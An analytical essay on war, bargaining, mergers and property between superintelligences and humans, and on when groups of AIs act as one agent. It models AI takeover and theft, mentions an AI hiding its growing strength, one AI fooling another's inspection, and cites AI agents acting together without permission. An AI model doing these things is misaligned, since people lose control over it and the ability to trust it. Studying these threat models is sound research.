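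Superintelligences might be better than governments at working out who would win a war. That would remove disagreement about the odds, but Fearon shows that two sides who agree on them may still fight if neither can commit to a deal. Suppose the stronger side would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first and 0.55 if its rival did, and war would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what is in dispute. The stronger side will then hold off only if it gets a share of at least 0.75, and its rival only if that share is no more than 0.65. No division satisfies both, because the advantage of striking first, 0.3, exceeds their combined losses from war, 0.2. Fearon doubts that such advantages have often caused wars by themselves, since European governments had earlier lived at peace with the same weapons they feared in July 1914. An AI that could disable every rival data centre in seconds might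 gain a much larger advantage from striking first.

Fast growth creates a different problem, because a power that is about to become stronger can promise to be generous later but will have no reason to keep the promise once it has the upper hand. Its rival may then attack while it still can. Fearon stresses that the rival may do this even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once it is weaker.

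In a simple version from Powell, war destroys a fraction d of everything, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both sides are patient, the declining side prefers to attack now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose war destroys a fifth of everything and the rising side's chance of winning is about to go from 0.3 to 0.6. If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it waits, the rising side can demand 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which leaves the declining side 0.52. Both would prefer a permanent 60–40 split in favour of the declining side to war now, but the rising side can't commit to keeping it.

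A slower change would give the rising side time to compensate its rival by handing over everything in dispute until the change was complete. If both sides value benefits 5% less for each year of delay, this is enough to prevent war when the rising side gains strength steadily over more than about 20 months. More patient powers would need longer, because the years of compensation matter less to them compared with everything that comes after. At a discount of 0.1% a year, the change would have to take about 87 years. A takeoff in which capability doubles every month could therefore be especially dangerous for patient AIs. The rising side might still avoid war by giving away some sources of its new strength, such as its chips.

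But a concession of this kind can also cause a war if it makes the other side much stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. In Powell's model, small concessions are safe if each changes the odds of winning only slightly. War is certain between patient sides only if one unavoidable concession would shift those odds by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of everything that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the threshold is 0.25. Giving up a region with the only factory that makes advanced chips might shift the odds that much.

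Staying armed may also take more resources than a war would destroy. Suppose the two sides would have to spend 25% of all resources on defence forever, while a war would destroy 20% and leave the winner with no one to defend against. Peace would leave 75% to share, but the two sides' expected gains from war add up to 80%, so no peaceful split could give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

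### Merging instead of trading

Two powers could stop spending resources on defending themselves against each other if their goals no longer conflicted. *What is a "value handshake"?* describes how superintelligences could avoid a war by dividing the universe according to their military strength, or by merging into one AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs. *values handshakes* describes merging as the more attractive option for superintelligences that trust each other. If the weights matched the odds of victory in the first example, the stronger side's goal would get a weight of 0.7 and the weaker side's 0.3.

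Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs' choice between trading and merging with the one companies face, which depends on the costs Coase described. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, since two AIs could build a third to pursue an agreed goal, whereas a merged company still has managers and staff with their own interests.

The two AIs would need to agree on the weights, the design of the new AI and a safe way to transfer their resources. LessWrong users have discussed building the new AI at a site that both can inspect, gradually transferring everything to it, and then shutting down the originals. If the AIs transferred their resources in 100 equal steps and checked each other after every step, one that stopped early would keep only about 1% more than it should. This works only if neither has hidden a reserve.

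Verifying what the new AI wants would be harder. People can't yet reliably read an AI's goals from its weights. Superintelligences might be able to, but one might also be able to design an AI that passed the other's inspection and then served only its designer. Each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength so that its own goals got more weight in the merged goal.

Some AIs might be unable to merge. An AI that people can still switch off or correct can't agree to a merger that would end their control unless they consent, and a government might refuse to let its AI adopt even 30% of a rival's goals. Mergers could also alarm outsiders. If two of three equal powers began to merge, the third might attack before they finished, because it would otherwise face a rival twice its size.

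A successful merger would end both rivalry and trade between the partners, so quila expected several superintelligences to produce much the same outcome as one. The partners could still remain separate minds. In SayIt's *conversation with plex* (2025), one speaker saw the Minds that run the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, as a kind of singleton with merged values. The speaker expected a real version to leave people almost irrelevant, even if they survived.

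### Treaties and second transitions

A treaty could keep the peace without merging anyone's goals. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered treaties among the powers of a multipolar world. A treaty could help them avoid wars and arms races, but they would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and each would have to believe that the others would comply. He thought advanced AI could make agreements easier to monitor and enforce. An enforcer strong enough to overrule every power would be a singleton, but one that could leave markets running. A treaty is therefore better for L Rudolf L's case than a value handshake.

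The treaty's rules on copying would matter a great deal. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of the same chapter, warns that if every new mind receives resources from a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run short. Suppose two powers, each with a million minds, agree to divide resources equally among all minds. If one power then grows to ten million minds, its share rises from 50% to 91%. The powers could prevent this by requiring each AI to provide for its copies out of its own holdings.

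Bostrom also pointed out that a multipolar outcome might not last. The first transition to machine intelligence could leave several powers, and a second could put one of them far ahead. For example, a world of computer simulations of human brains might later produce a much better kind of AI. A treaty to prevent this would have to cover such inventions before anyone knew what they were, and a power that expected to invent something like this would have a strong reason to hide its research.

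### What people could expect

Suppose an AI had a 99% chance of defeating humanity, and war would leave each side worse off by 0.5% of the resources in dispute. War would then be worth 98.5% of those resources to the AI and 0.5% to people, so a peaceful deal would leave people with between 0.5% and 1.5%. If the resources were the Sun's whole output, even 0.5% would give each of ten billion people more than nine times as much power as all of humanity uses today.

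That lower limit assumes that people would lose little by fighting. If they put those losses at 0.01 or more, perhaps because defeat would mean extinction, they would do no better by fighting than by accepting nothing. The upper limit depends on how much damage they could do to the AI, so it would fall as the AI's defences improved.

People would also be the declining side. An AI might offer them half of everything while they could still switch it off, but once they couldn't, it would have no reason to keep the promise unless it cared about them or about keeping its word. If its chance of winning a fight were about to rise from 0.5 to 0.99, the increase of 0.49 would be well above the 0.25 that leads to war in Powell's example. People would then do better to act early, and an AI that knew this would have a reason to hide its growing strength.

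L Rudolf L thought fairly strong property rights would probably continue, and that the simplest scenario was that ownership would carry over from before superintelligence to after it. Part of the argument was that humanity's main advantage is that it starts out owning a lot, so if property rights fail, people probably won't survive for long anyway. This is a good reason to protect property rights, but it isn't evidence that they will last.

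Quila replied, in effect, that a superintelligence could reach its goals without negotiating with people. Another commenter hoped that a pact between two superintelligences might prevent violence. Quila asked why such a pact would protect anyone else, given that a single superintelligence would have no reason to. The bargaining model supports quila here. Two AIs that can badly hurt each other have a reason to respect each other's property, but that reason doesn't extend to the property of a third party that can't hurt either of them.

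People might still benefit from rules that AIs need for themselves. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes Robin Hanson, who compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little to offer as workers, but they can live well in a country whose laws protect their savings. If AIs used property law to deal with each other, an exception for human property might undermine the system they all relied on. But according to the essay, AIs would probably coordinate much more easily than people can, for example by merging. They would then have less need for laws that also protect people.

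### Would people have anything to sell?

Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 1,000 chips or cook 100 meals, while a person can design one chip or cook one meal. The AI gives up ten chip designs for each meal it cooks, and the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person cooks and the AI gives the person five designs for each meal. Because of this difference, which economists call comparative advantage, even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade, as long as the trade itself takes few resources.

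This doesn't guarantee enough to live on. If a machine can do a person's job for $1 a day, employers won't pay the person much more, even if food and housing cost $10. *Superintelligence 17* reports that if substitutes for people were cheap, regulation was light and property was well protected, wages would fall to around the price of those substitutes, possibly below subsistence. Owners of capital would receive all the income and could become very wealthy.

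The cost of living could also rise. Feeding one person takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland. A solar farm on the same land might produce 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool about a dozen H100 chips. By the estimate given earlier, each chip does roughly as many operations a second as a human brain. If that computing were worth more than one person's work, its owner could outbid the person for the land.

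The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, is more optimistic. He expects people who work well with smart machines to become extremely wealthy and to pay others for personal services such as coaching and friendship. That could support many people, but only if some people are still rich and prefer human service.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more pessimistic model of trade. It assumes that the amount of money is fixed and that each agent always spends the same share of its money on each seller. In the simplest case, two agents spend everything on each other, so each ends up with half the money. If one of them buys only from itself, it eventually collects all the money. Buying from the other therefore makes sense only if each dollar spent there brings at least twice the benefit of a dollar the agent spends on itself.

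Cai and colleagues consider two powerful AIs and two weaker agents, such as people. They assume that a dollar always buys more from either AI than from a weaker agent. The AIs therefore never buy from the weaker agents, who would run out of money if they bought from the AIs. In equilibrium, the AIs trade only with each other, as do the weaker agents, who gain nothing from the AIs' abilities.

This result depends on fixed prices. In an ordinary market, the weaker agents could lower their prices until the AIs found something worth buying, which is how comparative advantage works. The AIs might also want to buy the weaker agents' land. Even if the weaker agents gain nothing from superintelligence, they could do worse, because in this model they keep their property and can go on trading with each other.

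### Why a superintelligence might not take everything

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) allows for theft. It assumes that a superintelligence cares nothing about human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. It then weakens people's position step by step.

| People's position | What restrains the AI | What the AI does if this works |
|---|---|---|
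| They can punish theft | Sanctions | Trades |
| They can move to a rival AI | The loss of future income | Takes only a little |
| They can't leave | The loss of future production | Taxes them |
| The AI has only one chance to take their zinc | They produce only what they need | Pays in advance |

To see how the third case works, suppose the AI can take 100 units of zinc now, after which discouraged people produce only 10 a year for it to take. Alternatively, it can tax them 40 units every year. Thompson shows that it does better by taxing if

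δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what it can take now, s is what it can take each later year, T is the yearly tax, and δ is how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. In the example, δ must be at least 60/90, or two thirds. Thompson expects digital minds to be patient because they can make backups and have no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to be short-sighted, which some researchers hope would make them safer, could encourage them to steal.

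Fast growth weakens this argument. If an AI can double its resources every year by investing them, a unit now is worth two units next year, so even an endlessly patient AI would act as if δ were one half and, in the example, would steal. But if people's production also doubled every year, taxing them would still be better than stealing.

A more basic problem is that the AI must want what people produce. Thompson answers that the AI would have better uses for its computing power than making zinc, so it would leave that work to people. But an AI that could build more machines could do both. If machines on the same land could supply 500 units a year, people would be in the way, and the AI would gain nothing by taxing them. People could still offer to pay the AI to leave them alone, as Thompson suggests for an AI that harms people only as a side effect, but they would have little to pay with.

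Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. A value handshake could take away the option of leaving, because merged AIs wouldn't compete for people. The better outcomes aren't necessarily good. Thompson acknowledges that the third case includes slavery, in which the AI would keep people healthy for as long as they were productive.

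Seizing power could also be risky for the AI. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans points out that an AI starts with no special means of taking other people's resources. In Thompson's summary, Gans argues that it may hold back because it couldn't control the other AIs it would need to acquire those resources. A superintelligence that knew how to give a new AI the right goals wouldn't have this problem, and Thompson assumes it could control its helpers.

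### When machines crowd out everything else

People could lose everything even if nobody fought, stole or merged. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model a market in which machines use electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine copies its own software into the machines it makes. An efficient machine makes a single replacement and spends the rest of its output on goods for people, but a copying error might produce a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement.

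If buyers can see exactly how every machine will behave, prices can stop such errors from spreading. The faulty machines sell for nothing, so firms give them less electricity and they die out. But if buyers' information is even slightly imperfect, Ely and Szentes find that the only stable outcome is for machines to make nothing but machines. Electricity then sells for nothing, and people consume nothing even though they own the electricity and the firms.

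Small errors spread because they are hard to detect. Suppose a faulty machine makes 1% too many copies, and buyers catch and destroy only 0.1% of the faulty machines in each generation. After 1,000 generations, there would be about 7,700 times as many faulty machines as at the start.

The proof assumes that very small faults have a negligible chance of being detected. Suppose instead that measurement errors were spread evenly up to a hard limit of 10% either way. If a machine made 1% too many copies, its measured excess would then be above 10% in 5% of cases, and if buyers destroyed all its copies whenever that happened, the fault would die out. Ely and Szentes also assume that people can't change the software. If people could replace it in every new machine, faults would no longer pass from one generation to the next.

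## When does a group of AI systems act as one agent?

Several superintelligences could act as one agent without merging into one mind. In the fifth step of the reply, L Rudolf L granted that there are strong reasons to expect this of any group of sufficiently capable agents. One reason is that such a group should waste very little. If its members never pass up a change that helps one of them without harming another, their joint choices begin to look like those of one mind with one goal.

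### One goal made from several

Suppose two AIs share a rocket and have to agree where to send it.

| Destination | Value to the Mars AI | Value to the Venus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 10 | 0 |
| Venus | 0 | 10 |
| An asteroid | 7 | 7 |

All three destinations are Pareto-efficient, because any switch would leave one of the AIs worse off. Each is also the best choice according to some weighted sum of the two AIs' values:

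w · (value to the Mars AI) + (1 − w) · (value to the Venus AI)

The sum is highest for the asteroid if w is between 0.3 and 0.7, for Mars if w is higher, and for Venus if w is lower. An outsider who saw the rocket leave for the asteroid could therefore describe the pair as one agent that cares about both goals to a similar degree.

This description fails if the asteroid is worth only 4 to each AI. The asteroid is still Pareto-efficient if the AIs must pick one of the three destinations, but no weights make it the best choice, because its weighted sum is always 4 while either Mars or Venus has a weighted sum of at least 5. If the AIs can toss a coin between Mars and Venus, each gets an expected value of 5, so the asteroid is no longer Pareto-efficient.

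*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that when several parties share one machine, every Pareto-efficient policy for the machine maximises some weighted sum of what the parties expect to get. The proof relies on lotteries, which make the set of possible results convex, so that a graph of it has no dents. A straight line can then touch its edge at any point, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

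The economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem in 1955. He assumed that each member of a group ranks gambles by their expected value on the member's own scale, and that the group ranks them the same way on a scale of its own. He also assumed that everyone agrees on the odds, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the group's scale must be a weighted sum of the members' scales.

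Harsanyi's theorem can't show that a group will become an agent, because it assumes that the group ranks gambles as consistently as one agent would. A group may have good reasons not to, as the economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967. If Mars and Venus are the only destinations and the AIs have equal weights, going to Mars and going to Venus each score 5, so tossing a coin between them also scores 5 on average. But the AIs may prefer the coin toss because it is fair, and a group with that preference isn't maximising expected value.

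In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that a market reaches an outcome that maximises a weighted sum of the participants' values if there is competition, production is convex and participants gain less from each extra unit of a good. These conditions are close to those of the welfare theorems. A participant has a higher weight if one more dollar would add little for them, so the rich usually count for more. The computing owner and the probe owner valued payment equally, so they had equal weights and their trade led to the same split of energy as the single planner's.

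To act as one agent, a group has to keep the same weights from one choice to the next, since it is easy to find weights that fit a single choice. Suppose that on Monday the pair can give the Mars AI 3 or the Venus AI 1, and on Tuesday it can give the Mars AI 1 or the Venus AI 3. If the pair favors the Venus AI on Monday and the Mars AI on Tuesday, each ends up with 1. Each choice was efficient on its own, but the opposite choices would have given each AI 3. Any fixed weights would have prevented this, so a group that plans ahead has a reason to choose one set and keep it.

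### Can outsiders exploit a group with no single goal?

A group that decides by majority vote can lack even a consistent ranking of its options. This could happen if three AIs voted on whether to spend their energy on computing, probes or a telescope.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | Computing | Probes | Telescope |
| Second AI | Probes | Telescope | Computing |
| Third AI | Telescope | Computing | Probes |

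Computing beats probes, probes beat the telescope, and the telescope beats computing, each by two votes to one. If all rankings were equally likely, three voters ranking three options would produce such a cycle one time in 18.

An outsider could exploit the cycle by demanding one unit of energy from the group for each change of plan. A majority would agree to give up the energy each time, to move from computing to the telescope, then to probes, then back to computing. The group would end up with its original plan and three fewer units of energy. Philosophers call this a money pump. A coherence argument concludes that capable agents must have consistent goals, because they won't let anyone do this to them.

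Cycles are hard to avoid by changing the voting rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a rule that makes one member a dictator can produce a consistent group ranking from every set of member rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and compare each pair of options only by how members rank that pair. A weighted sum avoids the problem because it also uses how strongly each member prefers one option to another. But a group can stop a money pump without adopting a weighted sum, for example by refusing to reopen questions it has already settled.

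AI researchers have often made the stronger claim that theorems prove any agent must maximise expected utility or else follow strategies that are worse by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives four conditions under which an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it does not concern such strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it applies only to agents that already meet one of the four conditions, completeness.

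An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley gives the example of someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, they have a gap in their preferences. Groups can easily have such gaps, because their members may disagree.

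### Committees in which everyone has a veto

In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that a group can be impossible to exploit and still have no single goal, provided it only makes changes that every member accepts. Such a group never goes through a series of changes that returns everyone to where they started with less energy, because somebody would veto the last step. Wentworth thought financial markets worked this way. They are very hard to exploit, but their behavior depends on how wealth is currently divided among the traders, so no fixed goal describes them.

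Wentworth changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. Their example is a pair of friends who must agree on a pizza.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David would both swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair's lack of a preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings isn't indifference. If anchovy were as good as mushroom and as good as pepperoni, mushroom and pepperoni would be equally good, but both friends prefer pepperoni.

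John and David could both gain by giving up their vetoes. If John allows the swap from mushroom to anchovy, he loses 1 and David gains 2. If David allows the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, he loses 1 and John gains 2. When both swaps happen equally often, each friend gains a net 1 for every two swaps. Together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single agent might.

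The contract may need a lottery. Suppose the friends share many pizzas and can make three swaps from anchovy to pepperoni for every one from mushroom to anchovy. David would then gain 2 and lose 3. He could still agree to a contract that removes his veto with a probability of one third, because each friend would again expect to gain 1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of this kind has an incentive to sign such contracts until it has one goal. They challenge economists who think that markets have no single goal, since someone should then be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts and charging a fee.

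Their argument is informal, and they list several weaknesses. The friends ignore the future when they swap pizzas but think about it when they sign the contract. The friends' estimates of which swaps will come up could change, so they may need a contract that adapts to new information. If they disagree about those odds, there may be no lottery that suits both. Negotiations could fail. And whoever loses the lottery would want to take the veto back, so the contract has to be enforceable.

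Thornley had offered a simpler way to avoid exploitation. Suppose the friends toss a coin whenever they disagree. An outsider could offer them anchovy for their pepperoni and then mushroom for their anchovy. If they accepted both offers, they would end up with a topping they both like less than pepperoni. They can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. According to Thornley, an agent that knows what offers are coming and can plan ahead can follow this rule without ever acting against its own preferences.

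These arguments are more compatible than they seem. Thornley's rule protects the friends from a sure loss, but it doesn't get them the extra pepperoni that a contract could. So a group can avoid exploitation without adopting one goal, but it has a reason to adopt one if its members could gain by it. That reason is stronger for a group than for one mind with gaps in its preferences, because a group has real members who can bargain. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) similarly treats coherence as a pressure on AI systems. Such a pressure may act slowly, or be outweighed by something else, such as distrust between the members.

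Whether anyone can exploit a group also depends on who is trying. If you can't pump resources out of a system, one speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* would call it agent-like only "with respect to you". A stock market that no human trader can beat might still lose money steadily to a superintelligence.

### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the odds. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what an efficient group does when its members have different beliefs. In the version co-written with Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

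If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice, who is 90% sure it is red, expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27. Both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights would make the robot carry out the bet once it has seen the cake. With equal weights, giving one person everything scores 15 and sharing scores 20, so the robot would cut the cake in half. If it favoured one person by more than two to one, that person would get the whole cake whatever its colour. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient machine must instead multiply each member's weight by the probability that this member had given to what the machine went on to observe:

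new weight = old weight × probability the member gave to the observation

When the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, compared with 10 for sharing it.

Small differences in forecasting accuracy compound. Suppose one AI expects an event to happen 60% of the time, another expects 50%, and it happens in 60 of 100 cases. If the AIs began with equal weights, the better forecaster's weight is now 7.5 times the other's. If the pattern continues for 1,000 cases, its weight is more than 500 million times the other's, and the other AI's goals have almost no influence on what the machine does.

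A machine with shifting weights can still be one agent. In the proof, it behaves as if a weighted coin toss at the start had decided whether it is in Alice's world and serves Alice, or in Bob's world and serves Bob. It gradually learns which world it is in and acts accordingly. Critch's result therefore limits when Harsanyi's fixed weights apply, but doesn't show that groups with different beliefs can't act as one agent.

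The result holds for members that disagree even though they know each other's beliefs. Superintelligences that could share all their evidence might have few disagreements left to bet on. Those that did bet would also need a way to make the loser honor the contract. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties must be willing to uphold it after the machine has settled their bets, but a losing power that still controlled its own weapons might refuse.

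### Why a market may not behave like one buyer

Markets connect many agents that have no contract to act together. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that even if every individual in a market is perfectly consistent, we can infer very little about the market's total demand. We can infer only that relative prices are all that matter, that the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and that demand doesn't jump when prices change slightly. As long as no price is close to zero, almost any pattern of demand that meets these conditions could come from some group of consistent individuals.

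Two AIs are enough to show how this happens. One owns 10 units of energy and uses 3 units of energy with each unit of metal, while the other owns 10 units of metal and uses 3 of them with each unit of energy. They trade with outsiders at a given price for energy, measured in metal.

| Price of energy | Energy owner uses | Metal owner uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 energy, 2.5 metal | 2.5 energy, 7.5 metal | 10 energy, 10 metal |
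| 2 | 8.6 energy, 2.9 metal | 2 energy, 6 metal | 10.6 energy, 8.9 metal |

When the price of energy doubles, the pair uses more energy, because the higher price makes the metal owner poorer and the energy owner, which mostly wants energy, richer.

No single buyer with a fixed ranking would behave like this. When the price of energy was 1, the pair could have afforded 10.6 units of energy and 8.9 of metal with a little left over, but it chose 10 of each. When the price was 2, it could still have had 10 of each, but it chose 10.6 of energy and 8.9 of metal. The pair is efficient at every moment, and Negishi's weights exist at both prices. But the energy owner's weight rises relative to the metal owner's when energy becomes more expensive, so the pair has no stable goal.

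An outsider can't turn this into a money pump. After the trades at a price of 2, both AIs hold energy and metal in the proportions they want, so neither will trade back at any price. The pair therefore behaves like a market in Wentworth's first description, where the division of wealth acts as a hidden memory.

A group buys what a single buyer would if all its members want goods in the same proportions however rich they are, because then only their total wealth affects what the group buys. Identical copies of one AI might meet this condition, which would make a market among copies much easier to mistake for a single agent than a market among unrelated AIs. The copies would still be separate buyers if each kept its own account.

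### How to tell whether a group is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit start from judgements instead of purchases. In *Group Agency* (2011) they ask how a group can hold consistent beliefs when its members disagree. Their central problem is the discursive dilemma. Suppose three AIs will launch a probe only if the engine is safe and there is enough fuel.

| | Is the engine safe? | Is there enough fuel? | Should we launch? |
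|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second AI | Yes | No | No |
| Third AI | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each AI is consistent, but the group, voting by majority, accepts both reasons for launching and rejects the launch. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that any rule, not just majority voting, produces such contradictions in some cases if it treats all members alike and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

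The group can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the engine and the fuel, then deciding whether to launch from those two results. It will launch the probe, although two of its three members are against it. List and Pettit regard a group that organises itself like this as more than a summary of its members, because its judgement can differ from what most of them think.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sets out the wider debate about whether groups can be agents. List counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. He thinks firms, courts and states can qualify. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's organizational chart and decision-making rules turn the acts of its staff into acts of the corporation. Manuel Velasquez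 objected that actions always begin with the members. In his view, we can only speak as if a company had intentions, because intentions exist in minds and only individuals have minds.

Velasquez's objection matters for deciding whom to blame. It matters less to a rival or a regulator who wants to know what a group of AIs will do next. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for that purpose. A group is a collective agent if treating it as one correctly predicts how it will respond to changes. The test has five steps:

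1. Build a detailed model of the members, including how each one's policy depends on the others' policies and on the rules of their environment.
2. Build a simpler model in which one decision-maker replaces them.
3. Specify how to translate outcomes and interventions from the detailed model into the simpler one.
4. Intervene in the detailed model, for example by changing a member's preferences, and check that the simpler model gives the same result after translation.
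5. Check that the single decision-maker always responds in the best way for some goal, and that its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

The last condition rules out trivial cases. Anything a rock does is optimal for an agent that values all outcomes equally, but calling the rock an agent doesn't help us predict what it will do.

Suppose three citizens vote on how much pollution their country will allow, and their ideal levels are 1, 2 and 6. Each citizen's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and their ideal. If the country chooses the level with the smallest total loss, it chooses the average, 3. A new tax then lowers the third citizen's ideal from 6 to 3, and the country moves to 2. We can predict this by treating the country as one agent whose ideal fell from 3 to 2. If the country instead takes the median vote, it behaves like an agent whose ideal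 stays at 2 after the tax. But if it follows a randomly chosen citizen, we can't predict its choice from any single ideal.

Jørgensen and colleagues ran a larger version with five simulated countries and 1,000 citizens. They trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's goal, and compared its predictions with those of a baseline that ignored the changes. One of the voting rules, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, picks the level with the highest total value and charges people for the effect of their votes on others. The second-price rule for the lake house was a simple case of it.

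| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The good result for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves is nearly guaranteed, because summing the citizens' values gives a goal of exactly the form the model assumes for countries. The median vote is a better test because its fit isn't guaranteed. The poor result for random dictators is harder to interpret, because a random choice is difficult to predict with any model. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions.

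Jørgensen and colleagues also apply the test to a common design for AI systems that learn by trial and error. The system has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the action the critic rates most highly, and the critic only tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims for the highest reward, but they prove that in a simple one-step case the two together behave as one agent that aims for it. The whole system has a motive to manipulate its surroundings, but someone who checked each part separately would find no such motive.

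Another of their results is that a group can't be an agent in more than the trivial sense if its members' policies are completely fixed and never respond to changes in anyone else's policy or in how the environment works. This holds provided that the simpler model keeps all the information the group acts on. A thousand programs that each run a fixed routine would therefore not qualify, however impressive their combined output, but superintelligences that adjusted to each other's plans might.

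### Services or automated companies?

Drexler, who had earlier proposed markets among programs, doubted that superintelligence had to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task for whoever asks. One service might design chips and another test them, both far better than people could, without either having plans of its own. Even AI research could become a set of automated services, with people deciding what to use them for.

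Genewein and colleagues describe fully automated corporations that could count as group agents in List and Pettit's sense, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of any AI inside them. Developers might build such a corporation on purpose, or it could grow out of a market in AI services. Genewein and colleagues cite Drexler's report for the second possibility.

Services and group agents can therefore coexist. A company could consist only of services, with one that forecasts demand, one that sets prices, one that buys machines and one that moves money to whatever earned the most last month. None of them needs to have the company's growth as a goal. But if the combination reliably changes its behaviour in whatever way raises profit, a competitor would predict it best by treating it as one agent that seeks profit. Removing the service that moves money might end this, leaving a collection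 of tools. Whether Drexler's world contains large agents depends on how people connect the services and which combinations survive competition.

AI might make such companies more unified than human ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management that could change its instructions. A collective can also form without anyone planning it, as METR (2026) found when it investigated OpenAI agents that had acted together without permission in July 2026.

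### One agent from outside, an economy inside

L Rudolf L replied that the point about group agents had little bearing on what happens to humans within the system. The energy example supports this. If an outsider offered more energy at a fixed price, the computing owner and the probe owner would together buy as much as a single planner with both goals, and divide it the same way. The outsider couldn't tell from the purchases whether it was dealing with one mind or with two owners who pay each other.

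Firms and states are familiar examples of groups that can act as one agent. A firm signs contracts, sues its rivals and follows a strategy, while the people inside it negotiate over salaries and its divisions compete for budgets. A state can fight a war as one agent and still contain millions of businesses. So even if a group of superintelligences would be one agent, as quila and others predict, those inside the group might still own, sell or earn things.

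A merger would end the internal economy only if it also removed the members' separate resources and separate goals. Suppose the Mars AI and the Venus AI sign a value handshake but remain separate and keep their own fuel. If the Mars AI still cares only about Mars, it will contribute fuel to a Venus mission only if it gets something in return or the agreement forces it to. The pair may look like one agent from outside, but it still needs accounts, inspections and perhaps prices. Exchange between the two ends only if both rewrite themselves to want the weighted sum of their original goals, or transfer everything to a new AI that wants it.

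Some traces of ownership could survive a merger. If the AIs merged while they still disagreed about the facts, the new AI would have to track how much weight to give each founder's goals, with one founder's weight rising as the other's fell. These weights would work much like bank balances, although no separate owners would remain to spend them. The new AI might also trade with powers that had not joined. Exchange would disappear only if the merger included every owner, or if the merged AI took what the others owned.

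People could belong to such a group and have very little influence over it. An arrangement that gives human wishes a weight of one in a million can be just as efficient as one that gives them half, and the group may be just as hard to exploit and as easy to describe as one agent. If people kept property and the group still used markets internally, they could at least sell, refuse to sell or hire AIs to represent them. People who had given up their property in return for some weight in the group's common goal would depend entirely on how much weight they had negotiated and whether the group kept to it.
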